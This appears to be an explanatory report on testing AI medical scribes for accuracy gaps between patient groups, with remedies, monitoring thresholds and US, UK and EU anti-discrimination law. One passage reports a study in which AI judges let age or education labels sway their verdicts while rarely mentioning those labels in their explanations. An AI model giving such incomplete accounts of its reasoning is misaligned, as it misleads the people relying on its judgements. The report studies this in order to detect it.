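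An automatic scorer can have a good overall score and still make far more errors on some kinds of text than on others. Crayton tested one that looked for unsupported claims in answers to six kinds of prompt. It scored 0.916 on F1, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds. Some of that range could be chance, because each kind had only 48 answers. In a larger comparison of two prompts, the scorer measured a gap of 9.3 points, while a second AI rater measured 2.3 points on the same answers. The study had no human ratings to show which gap was right, and it compared prompts rather than patients.

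If humans have checked a sample of an AI reviewer's decisions, the hospital can correct the measured rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

For Spanish speakers in the example, this gives (18% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 10%. The hospital needs separate false-alarm and catch rates for each group. If it estimates these rates from a small sample, the corrected gap can be too uncertain to use. When Crayton tried such a correction, the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

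Preventing differences between reviewers is better than correcting for them later. Every reviewer should use the same written standard and check notes from every group. Bilingual clinicians who review the Spanish consultations should also review some of the English ones, or a difference between reviewers will look like a difference between languages.

Reviewers should also not know which group a patient belongs to. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving a writer's age or education changed AI judges' verdicts, while gender labels had almost no effect. The judges almost never mentioned the age label in their explanations, and how often they mentioned education varied between judges and tasks. Asking reviewers for their reasons therefore can't replace hiding the group. Anyone who listens to the recording will hear the patient's accent, so one person can listen and list the relevant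 facts in English, and another can check the note against that list, with names and other clues to the patient's group removed.

Using more than one AI reviewer gives some protection against a single reviewer's errors. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small models assessed the same medical answers. Their average agreement was only 0.118, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For one pair of writing styles, two of the reviewers reached opposite conclusions about which style led to more advice to see a doctor, and both results were statistically significant. A hospital using only one of these reviewers would have had no reason to doubt its result.

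### Finding the stage that causes the gap

Now suppose the 6-point gap remains when the hospital compares similar consultations and uses one standard for all reviews. It can look for the cause by replacing one stage of the scribe at a time and keeping everything else the same. The most useful replacement is usually the transcript. The hospital runs the drafting model twice on each consultation, once with the machine transcript and once with a careful human one:

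| Transcript | Facts omitted, English speakers | Facts omitted, Spanish speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Human | 8% | 9% | 1 point |

About 5 of the 6 points come from speech recognition. The remaining point may come from the drafting model or from chance. The change from 6 points to 1 needs its own confidence interval, which the hospital can calculate by resampling patients and keeping each patient's two notes together.

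In an early experiment of this kind, *ACI-BENCH* (2023) found that replacing human transcripts with machine ones made no remarkable difference to the notes' scores. But those were average scores from older models, and an average can hide a problem that affects one group.

**Speaker labelling.** A human transcript corrects both the words and the labels that show who said them. *Beyond Time Saved* gives a reason to test these separately, because scribes can struggle to tell a patient's own words from a relative's translation. The hospital can make two more versions of each transcript, one with only the labels corrected and one with only the words corrected:

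| Words | Speaker labels | Omission gap |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | 6 points |
| Machine | Corrected | 5 points |
| Corrected | Machine | 3 points |
| Corrected | Corrected | 1 point |

Correcting the speaker labels alone removes 1 point of the gap and correcting the words alone removes 3, but correcting both removes 5. The combined effect is larger than the sum because some facts need both corrections. If the patient says "I stopped taking the tablets" and the transcript has her daughter saying "I started taking the tablets", correcting only the word or only the speaker still leaves the patient's statement out of the note. The hospital should report that word errors account for 3 to 4 points and label errors for 1 to 2, depending on which it corrects first.

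To test the drafting model, the hospital gives the same human transcripts to a different model with the same instructions. If the remaining one-point gap disappears, the original model is a likely cause. If several models produce the same gap, the instructions or the consultations may be the cause. For example, a template with no space for a patient's own description of her illness could lead any model to leave it out.

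**Clinicians' edits.** If the gap is 6 points in the drafts and 8 in the signed notes, editing has widened it. Some doctors may edit less, or some patients' drafts may be harder to correct. Having the same doctors edit drafts from both groups, with the same time for each, can help separate these explanations. The test is imperfect because a doctor who wasn't in the room can't correct a draft from memory.

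If a scribe accepts only audio, the hospital can test it on a new recording of the human transcript, read in a quiet room by an actor whose speech the scribe handles well. If the gap shrinks, the sound of the original recordings was probably part of the problem.

### Looking inside the model

Stage swapping can show that the drafting model causes a gap, but not how. Researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can sometimes investigate this. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces sets of numbers called activations. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one text into the model's processing of another and see how the output changes.

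*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When asked to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, the model described a woman in 94% of cases, while women make up about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers then copied the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into one of the middle layers. When they at least doubled the strength of the copied activations, the model described a man every time. Activations for the word "prostate" had the same effect, so the model can represent a patient's gender even when nobody states it. The model's representation of race was more spread out across the layers and harder to change.

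The researchers also tested whether these representations affected a medical judgement. They took hospital summaries for 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced words that revealed gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The answer was yes 3.5 percentage points more often when they set the gender internally to female than when they set it to male. Stating the gender in the prompt produced a similar gap of 3.6 points. The gap between Black and White patients was 8.25 points when the researchers set race internally and 4.3 points when they stated it in the prompt, but the internal result varied widely with the wording of the question.

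A supplier could use this method to check, without changing the transcript, whether a gap in its notes depends on how the model represents gender. It would need a control, because patching can disturb the model. Finding a representation of gender doesn't prove bias, since a scribe needs to know a patient's gender to choose the right pronoun. The study covered only one model, and others may represent gender differently.

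Most buyers can't run these tests because they can't access a commercial model's activations. They can ask whether the supplier has run them, but should still ask for results from finished notes. A supplier that has found where its model represents gender may not know whether the model leaves out more of women's symptoms than men's.

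## Reducing a gap and monitoring it

A remedy works best when it addresses the stage that causes the gap. If speech recognition accounts for 5 points of a 6-point gap, new instructions for the drafting model will have little effect. Most evidence on remedies comes from general speech recognition or other kinds of medical text, so a hospital should test any remedy on its own scribe before relying on it.

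### Remedies for each cause

**Accents and dialects.** If speech recognition makes more errors with some accents, the supplier can train it further on speech from people with those accents. Ronquillo (2026), in a commentary on nursing also called *Beyond Time Saved*, writes that this can sometimes reduce errors linked to accent, dialect or an ageing voice. Gaps that come from the original training data need changes earlier in development, which a hospital can't make. The two kinds of gap overlap, because a system often struggles with an accent that was rare in its training data.

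The supplier also has to choose the right recordings. In older work on voice commands and dictation, Meta found that speakers' ethnicity and location were poor indicators of their accents. Its researchers grouped recordings automatically instead, and training with their method reduced error rates by 10% in relative terms. If every group's error rate fell by the same relative amount, most of a gap would remain. For example, error rates of 30% and 20% would fall to 27% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 10 percentage points to 9.

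**Noise.** When one group's clinic is noisy, a hospital can quickly try a better microphone. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* on its scribe, Dragon Copilot, advises customers to choose and place microphones carefully. Experiments with added noise show that noise causes errors, but they don't show that a new microphone will remove them. A hospital can test whether it does by recording the same consultations on the old and new microphones at once.

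A microphone may not help when the scribe confuses speakers. Microsoft says Dragon Copilot can reliably distinguish only two speakers. It identifies the clinician and groups everyone else together, so the patient and her daughter in the consultation about dizziness could share one label.

A professional interpreter could write down the patient's symptoms, medicines and allergies, and the doctor could compare this record with the draft. This would catch some mix-ups but miss the interpreter's mistakes. In the test by Rabotin and colleagues, one interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, and a scribe then wrote that there were "no other hearing problems". The interpreter's record would probably have left out the remark too, so a second bilingual person should check some recordings. According to the California Health Care Foundation's *AI and Language Access in Health Care*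 (2026), US federal guidance does not let AI, such as a scribe, replace a human interpreter in clinical conversations.

A hospital or supplier can change the model's instructions for drafting notes, for example by telling it to keep a patient's own description of her pain. This takes little work, but it may fix one gap and leave another. Asking speech models to identify the likely disease before advising on surgery removed the gender gaps in their advice, but not the age gaps.

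The supplier may also need a different training target, such as notes checked against recordings instead of drafts that doctors signed unchanged. The best evidence for changing a target comes from the algorithm that selected patients for extra care. A target that included health as well as cost removed most of the gap in illness. A scribe does a very different job, so it may benefit less.

Switching to another scribe may reduce the gap, but average ratings can't show which scribe works better for a particular group. In a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, clinicians reported significant inaccuracies about as often with Microsoft's DAX (2.7 on a five-point scale) as with Nabla (2.8). To choose between them, a hospital should run the same recordings from its own patients through both.

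Some hospitals build their own scribes. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes one at Singapore General Hospital that supports English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese. The researchers observed consultations only in the first three languages, so the study provides no evidence about the scribe's notes in Tamil or Cantonese.

### Training on the hardest cases

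Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, tested a way to reduce gaps during training. Models usually learn from small batches of cases, and ordinary training uses every case in the batch. Their algorithm uses only the hardest ones:

1. Calculate a difficulty score for each case in the batch.
2. Select a fixed share of the cases with the highest scores.
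3. Adjust the model using only those cases.

The difficulty score has two parts. The first, cross-entropy loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the words in the correct text. The second, ranking loss, is high when the model fails to prefer a better version of the text to a worse one. For each pair of neighbouring versions in the ranking, it is:

ranking loss = max(0, Δ − score of better version + score of worse version)

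Here Δ is the margin by which the better version's score should exceed the worse version's. If the margin is 0.1 and the model scores the better version 0.60 and the worse one 0.55, the loss is 0.05. If it scores them 0.80 and 0.55, the loss is zero. The researchers ranked the versions by how many words they shared with the correct text and how well they identified 14 kinds of chest X-ray finding.

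The selection formula doesn't use race, sex or age, so a supplier can use it without knowing patients' ethnicity. However, it helps a group only when that group has more of the difficult cases.

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks, none of which involved a conversation: writing reports from chest X-rays, summarising those reports and summarising medical research papers. The X-rays came from one Boston hospital, and the largest model was Llama 2 13B, which is now old. On the X-ray tasks, the average gap between groups fell by 35%, while overall accuracy usually changed by less than 2% in relative terms.

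About two-thirds of the average gap therefore remained. Such figures can also hide a loss for the better-served group. Suppose two equally large groups score 52 and 48 before training, and 50.6 and 48 after it. The gap has fallen by 35% and the average by only 1.4%, but neither group has improved. In the actual study, some scores for X-ray reports rose for men and older patients, who had started with lower word-overlap scores, so the improvement did not come entirely from losses in the better-served groups. A buyer should still ask for each group's results before and after a remedy.

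A case may look hard because the doctor's reference note is wrong or incomplete, and this algorithm would then give the faulty note extra weight. A scribe supplier would therefore need to check the reference notes against recordings first.

### Remedies that fail or move the harm

The researchers also added male cases until they equalled the female ones, but men's results remained worse. This was a weak test of adding data, because the training set already had 50,273 male and 51,965 female cases, so matching them required only about 3% more male cases. The result is better evidence that equal numbers of cases don't guarantee equal accuracy.

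Improving one measure could also make another worse. Before the remedy, texts about Black patients shared more words with the correct text than texts about White patients did, but they generally scored lower on medical findings. A developer who looked only at shared words might have focused on White patients and widened the gap in findings.

The version of Whisper adapted for Malay is a clearer example of a remedy shifting harm. It invented less text during silence but often deleted speech that contained repetition, which could be a problem for people who stammer. After any remedy, testers should rerun the tests for every group, including those that had no problem before.

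### What to ask a supplier

A buyer without access to the model can still write useful tests into the contract.

| Request | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| Results by race, language, accent and age | Error rates for transcripts and notes, the number of patients in each group, and confidence intervals |
| Details of the test data | Who spoke, where they were recorded, and whether the supplier also used the recordings for training |
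| Notice of updates | The new version, the date, what changed, and results for each group before and after |
| The right to run tests | A way to submit recordings, access to transcripts and unedited drafts, and permission to share results |

Interviewed in *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz recommends that contracts require regular results by group. He would also ask whether independent researchers have tested the product. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, 2026), whose co-authors include an employee of the scribe supplier Suki, says suppliers are best placed to describe the model they use and how they trained it. But suppliers often give only partial information about which patients' conversations they used.

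Biro expects that most US health care organisations may be unable to run their own tests. They can instead rely on results from suppliers and academic hospitals, or contribute to shared testing. The framework *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that small practices send anonymised notes to a network run by a professional society, where trained reviewers can look for patterns that no single practice would see.

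### What suppliers publish now

Published information falls well short of these requests. Microsoft warns in its whitepaper that Dragon Copilot may make errors with accents poorly represented in its training data. The whitepaper lists word error rate among its measures but gives no rates for any group. Microsoft's *Speech-to-text fairness information* describes tests by age and gender for the company's general speech recognition service, but a hospital would still need results for the scribe it plans to buy.

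Abridge's *Becoming the Benchmark for Healthcare AI* advertises a "15% relative improvement in transcription accuracy for accented English" over a leading competitor. If the competitor gets 20% of words wrong, this could mean 15% fewer errors, which would leave 17% of words wrong, or a 15% rise in accuracy from 80% to 92%, which would leave only 8% wrong. The page gives neither the actual error rates nor separate results for each accent.

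Abridge also reports 24% fewer word errors in clinical conversations overall. Suppose the competitor's error rates are 10% overall and 20% for accented speech, and the 15% means 15% fewer errors. Abridge's rates would then be 7.6% and 17%. Both are lower than the competitor's, but Abridge's error rate for accented speech would be 2.2 times its overall rate, compared with 2 times for the competitor. Abridge writes in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* that it analyses performance across patient subpopulations, so a buyer can reasonably ask for those results.

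The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US organisation that develops guidance for medical AI, has created a standard form for this information called the *Applied Model Card*. Suppliers can use it to describe a product's intended use, performance and risks. CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* reports that Nabla has published one, and that such information often exists but is hard to find and compare. A completed form is useful to a hospital only if it includes results for the groups the hospital serves.

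*Beyond Time Saved* examined six independent, peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in everyday use, and none reported results by patients' language or demographic group.

### Monitoring after launch

A scribe that passes its first test can get worse after an update. Rabotin and colleagues warn that suppliers change their models frequently and without notice. Microsoft compares new models with old ones before release, but an average improvement can hide a decline for one group. Gaps between accents have sometimes grown again in newer speech recognition systems.

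The hospital can keep a fixed set of recorded test consultations and run them through the scribe after every update. The set should include the groups and situations that caused problems before, and the supplier should not train on it. Suppose 100 recordings of Spanish speakers each mention an important allergy. After an update, the allergy disappears from 14 notes that used to include it and appears in 4 that used to omit it. If the update made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. The hospital should add new recordings occasionally, since its patients and clinics will change.

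**Reviews of real notes.** *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the scribe's draft. This can reveal omissions that they would miss when reading the draft alone. But if a hospital has 40 consultations a month with Somali interpreters, one in 20 is only two notes a month. The hospital should review a much larger share for small groups, and compare at least some of the notes with recordings, because clinicians forget things too.

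**Edits.** A low edit rate can mean good drafts or careless reading, and a hospital can tell which only if somebody also counts the errors:

| Average per note | English speakers | Patients with interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Errors the doctor corrected | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Errors in the signed note | 0.2 | 3.0 |

In this example, doctors make the same number of corrections for both groups, so monitoring edits alone would show no gap. Doctors' own estimates of their effort may not help much. Topaz cites a large Swedish study in which clinicians reported spending 4.7 minutes on notes, but the measured editing time was 93 seconds. Some of the difference may be time spent reading without typing. A hospital can test how well doctors catch errors more directly by giving them practice drafts with known mistakes and counting how many they find.

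**Complaints.** A low number of complaints from Spanish speakers would be weak evidence that their notes are accurate, because patients who can't read their notes in English are less likely to notice a mistake. The hospital can have an interpreter read some of the notes back to patients and ask what is missing.

### Thresholds for a pause

The hospital should decide before launch what result would make it stop using the scribe, and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, people who have already invested in the product may find reasons to delay stopping it. The Digital Medicine Society recommends naming a person responsible for each model and planning three possible responses to a problem: pausing, recalibrating or retiring the model.

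CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, released in July 2026, gives three thresholds for speech recognition:

- If word error rates differ by more than 10 percentage points between important groups, the hospital should arrange a fix and test again before continued use.
- If the largest gap by gender, dialect or accent exceeds 15 points, it should stop expanding the scribe to the affected patients.
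- If accuracy for one group is less than 90% of accuracy for another, it should review the problem before relying on the transcripts.

CHAI describes these as practical reference points because no universal clinical cut-off exists. These reference points can miss serious problems. Suppose the software gets 5% of words wrong for one group and 14% for another. The gap is only 9 points, and the second group's accuracy is 91% of the first's, so the software passes all three tests while making nearly three times as many errors for the second group.

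The gap between groups can also be small when the transcripts are terrible. In the home-care study that CHAI cites, Whisper's median error rates were 72% for White patients and 75% for Black patients. Whisper would pass both gap tests and narrowly fail the accuracy test. A hospital therefore needs to set both a maximum gap and a maximum error rate for the worst-served group, and to apply both limits to finished notes as well as transcripts.

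Thresholds also have to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital reviews 30 notes a month for a small group, and 5% of them normally contain a serious error. If it pauses use of the scribe whenever five or more notes have such an error, it has about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the true rate rises to 20%, it has about a 75% chance of pausing in any given month. With a threshold of four notes, the yearly chance of a false alarm would be about 53%.

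A single dangerous error needs a response before there are enough cases to calculate a rate. CHAI recommends a safety review whenever a signed note contains an error that could cause moderate or severe harm. The review can establish whether the same fault threatens other patients.

### When to withhold a scribe

A hospital could switch the scribe off for consultations where it performs badly. Topaz considers family meetings, interpreted visits, psychiatry and emergencies riskier than routine follow-ups. Biro recommends identifying settings where a scribe should not be used.

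Switching off the scribe also has disadvantages. In Stanford's emergency department, Preiksaitis and colleagues found that a scribe reduced doctors' documentation time by 72.6 seconds per visit during the shift but increased it by 9.1 seconds per visit afterwards. Patients may value the scribe too. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, 70% of 2,202 patients found it helpful. But only 4% of respondents were Black and 7% were Hispanic or Latino, so the survey is weak evidence of what those groups would lose.

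The time saved may also be smaller for these patients. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported that notes from consultations in other languages could contain more errors and need extensive editing. If correcting these drafts takes more than a minute longer than usual, a saving like Stanford's could disappear.

The most important comparison is between the scribe's notes and the notes doctors would write without it for the same patients. Suppose the scribe omits 10% of relevant facts for English speakers and 16% for Spanish speakers. If doctors working alone omit 20% for Spanish speakers, withdrawing the scribe from that group would make the group's notes worse and widen the gap from 6 points to 10. If doctors omit only 12%, withdrawing it would improve the notes and narrow the gap to 2 points. The hospital also has to compare serious errors, because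 a few invented diagnoses could outweigh a lower omission rate.

Any restriction on the scribe should be limited, as far as possible, to the consultations where the cause of the gap is present. If the scribe fails when relatives interpret, switching it off for all Spanish speakers would needlessly exclude those who speak directly to a Spanish-speaking doctor. The hospital can allow extra time for writing notes in the affected consultations, so those patients don't get less of the doctor's attention. It should also set a date to test the scribe again, or a temporary restriction could continue long after the problem has been fixed.

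## What the law requires organisations to check

As of December 2026, the main US, UK and EU laws don't require hospitals to measure an AI scribe's errors separately for each group of patients. Laws against discrimination still apply to hospitals that use scribes, and some require a reasonable effort to look for bias in clinical software. New York City's testing rule is much more specific, but it covers software that screens job applicants. Several of these laws changed during 2026, so older summaries are often out of date.

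### US health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added section 92.210, a rule on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. To judge whether an effort was reasonable, HHS considers the provider's size, whether the provider used the tool as intended, what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the provider has a process for evaluating its tools.

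It isn't clear whether the rule covers medical scribes. It applies to tools that support clinical decisions, and HHS narrowed its definition of these tools before issuing the final version, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination telehealth and AI*. A supplier could argue that a scribe only does paperwork, but that argument is much weaker if the scribe also suggests diagnoses. It is also unclear whether a recording "measures" a patient's race or age just because a model could guess them from it. A scribe that takes the patient's age and sex from the medical record fits the rule's wording better.

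A hospital can avoid these questions by treating its scribe as covered. The general ban on discrimination applies whether or not the scribe is covered, because it extends to the use of AI, as McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains.

A federal court has struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, and a Federal Register (2026) notice lists them. HHS (2026) told providers that the core protections remain in effect. The ruling was not about decision support tools, so section 92.210 still appears to be in force.

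HHS has changed its approach to race more substantially. On 23 July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it to. A scribe that omits more of what Spanish speakers say would usually have a disparate impact. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

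The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under Title VI rules of this kind, so enforcement depended on federal agencies. A patient whose notes are worse because of an unintended racial gap is now unlikely to get a remedy under Title VI. Section 92.210 is a separate rule, so hospitals still have to look for bias in the tools it covers, but HHS may be less willing to act on what they find.

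### UK health care

NHS England last updated its guidance on scribes on 29 July 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. NHS England also runs a national registry of suppliers, who certify their own compliance, so a listing is not independent evidence that a supplier's scribe works equally well for all patients.

UK regulators have changed their position on whether scribes are medical devices. Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* describes earlier guidance under which a scribe might have to be registered as a medical device if it used generative AI to summarise a consultation. National Health Executive reports that, under newer guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, a scribe is not a medical device if it only drafts notes for a professional to check. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology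 products* confirms that products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are still medical devices.

A scribe could become a medical device when its supplier adds a feature that suggests diagnoses. A scribe without such features doesn't have to meet the safety and performance requirements for devices, which leaves more of the testing to the buyer.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an organisation treats everyone the same way but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and can't show that this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The disadvantage doesn't have to be intentional. Income is not a protected characteristic, but race is, and it includes nationality and ethnic or national origin. A gap in a scribe's accuracy that affects people with a particular accent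 could therefore qualify as indirect discrimination.

Public bodies, including NHS trusts, must also give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it used live facial recognition, because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or gender bias. The supplier had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but ruled that it did not relieve the police of their duty. An NHS trust that buys a scribe without asking for results by ethnicity could face a similar challenge.

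### The EU and Colorado

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

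A scribe that suggests diagnoses could count as high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, while one that only drafts notes may never qualify.

The same amendment makes it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to use such information when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict reuse of the sensitive data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission extends to developers and users of other AI systems.

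The requirement to delete the data could conflict with monitoring, because a hospital that wants to rerun the same recordings after every update needs to keep them, along with the speakers' ethnicity. The hospital could use recordings of actors who have explicitly agreed to have this data kept, instead of relying on Article 4a to keep patients' data.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required organisations to take steps to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before it was due to start (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement that dropped that duty (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*).

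Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to software that materially influences important decisions about people, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists its main subjects as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. An employer could apparently meet these requirements without measuring whether its software rejects more women than men, although other laws would still prohibit discrimination.

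### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 does require a measurement. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) gives the fine for a first violation as $500.

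The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30% of one group and 21% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

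The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the federal guideline, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports the decision. New York's audits don't depend on the guideline because city law requires them.

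The ratio misses several things:

- **Chance.** If each group has 100 applicants, a gap at least as large as 30% against 21% would occur about 14% of the time even if the tool treated both groups equally. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.
- **Rejections.** If a tool accepts 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.91, comfortably above four-fifths. But it rejects the second group ten times as often. Comparing the accuracy of speech recognition between groups has the same weakness.
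- **Qualifications.** The ratio can't show whether the tool rejected people who could have done the job well.
- **Other groups.** The audits cover race and gender, so they would not detect a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants.

Few employers seem to have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so someone looking at an employer's website can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

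In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A law that required hospitals to audit scribes would need to define clearly which products it covers and assign someone to check the audits.

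### Mobley v. Workday

Age, which New York's audits leave out, is at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, a supplier of hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its tools had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claim to continue, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin saw the main issue as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on this age group.

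Workday then argued that federal age law protects existing employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had already read the law that way. Lin rejected the argument in 2026, HR Dive reports. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 22 June Lin also allowed nationwide claims under California law, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's headquarters there.

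In the latest ruling, on 6 July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the question of job applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. These rulings decide which claims can go ahead and don't establish that Workday's software discriminates.

### Should unequal results count without intent?

Mobley's case could continue only because US law can treat unequal results as discrimination without proof of intent. The Supreme Court established this principle in 1971 in a case against Duke Power, which required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. Both excluded Black workers more often than White workers, and the company had not shown that either requirement was related to doing the jobs well. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991.

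The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact liability since President Trump's executive order of April 2025. That September, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). The Justice Department removed the standard from its Title VI rules in December (Federal Register, 2025), and other departments followed.

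In June 2026, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. In their view, the law covers only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The lawyers would also presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job. By that standard, the workers who sued Duke Power might well have lost. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and private individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims over employment.

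The government's main argument, as in the executive order, is still that such liability leads organisations to balance their results by race. *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights* (Lucas, 2026) quotes Paula Stannard, who directs civil rights enforcement at HHS, as saying the department would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

Critics reply that discrimination will become harder to prove. On the day the EEOC rescinded the four-fifths rule, it also voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against this: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." The EEOC's chair argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still demand it during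 an investigation.

A test based on intent could miss some of the best-documented harms from AI systems, such as those caused by the algorithm that selected patients for extra care without using their race. The government's concern about balancing results matters less for a scribe than for hiring, because patients don't compete for accurate notes.

If a hospital responded to a gap by giving extra checks only to notes about Black patients, it would be deliberately treating patients differently by race, which could be unlawful even if the hospital meant well. It is safer to check every note from the noisy clinic, or every recording on which speech recognition performed poorly, and this also helps other patients with the same problem.

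Ignoring the gap is also a legal risk. The Justice Department has signalled that it will still use unequal outcomes to infer intentional discrimination, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?*. A hospital that has known for a year that its scribe omits more of what some patients say, and has done nothing, will find it harder to argue that the harm was unintentional.
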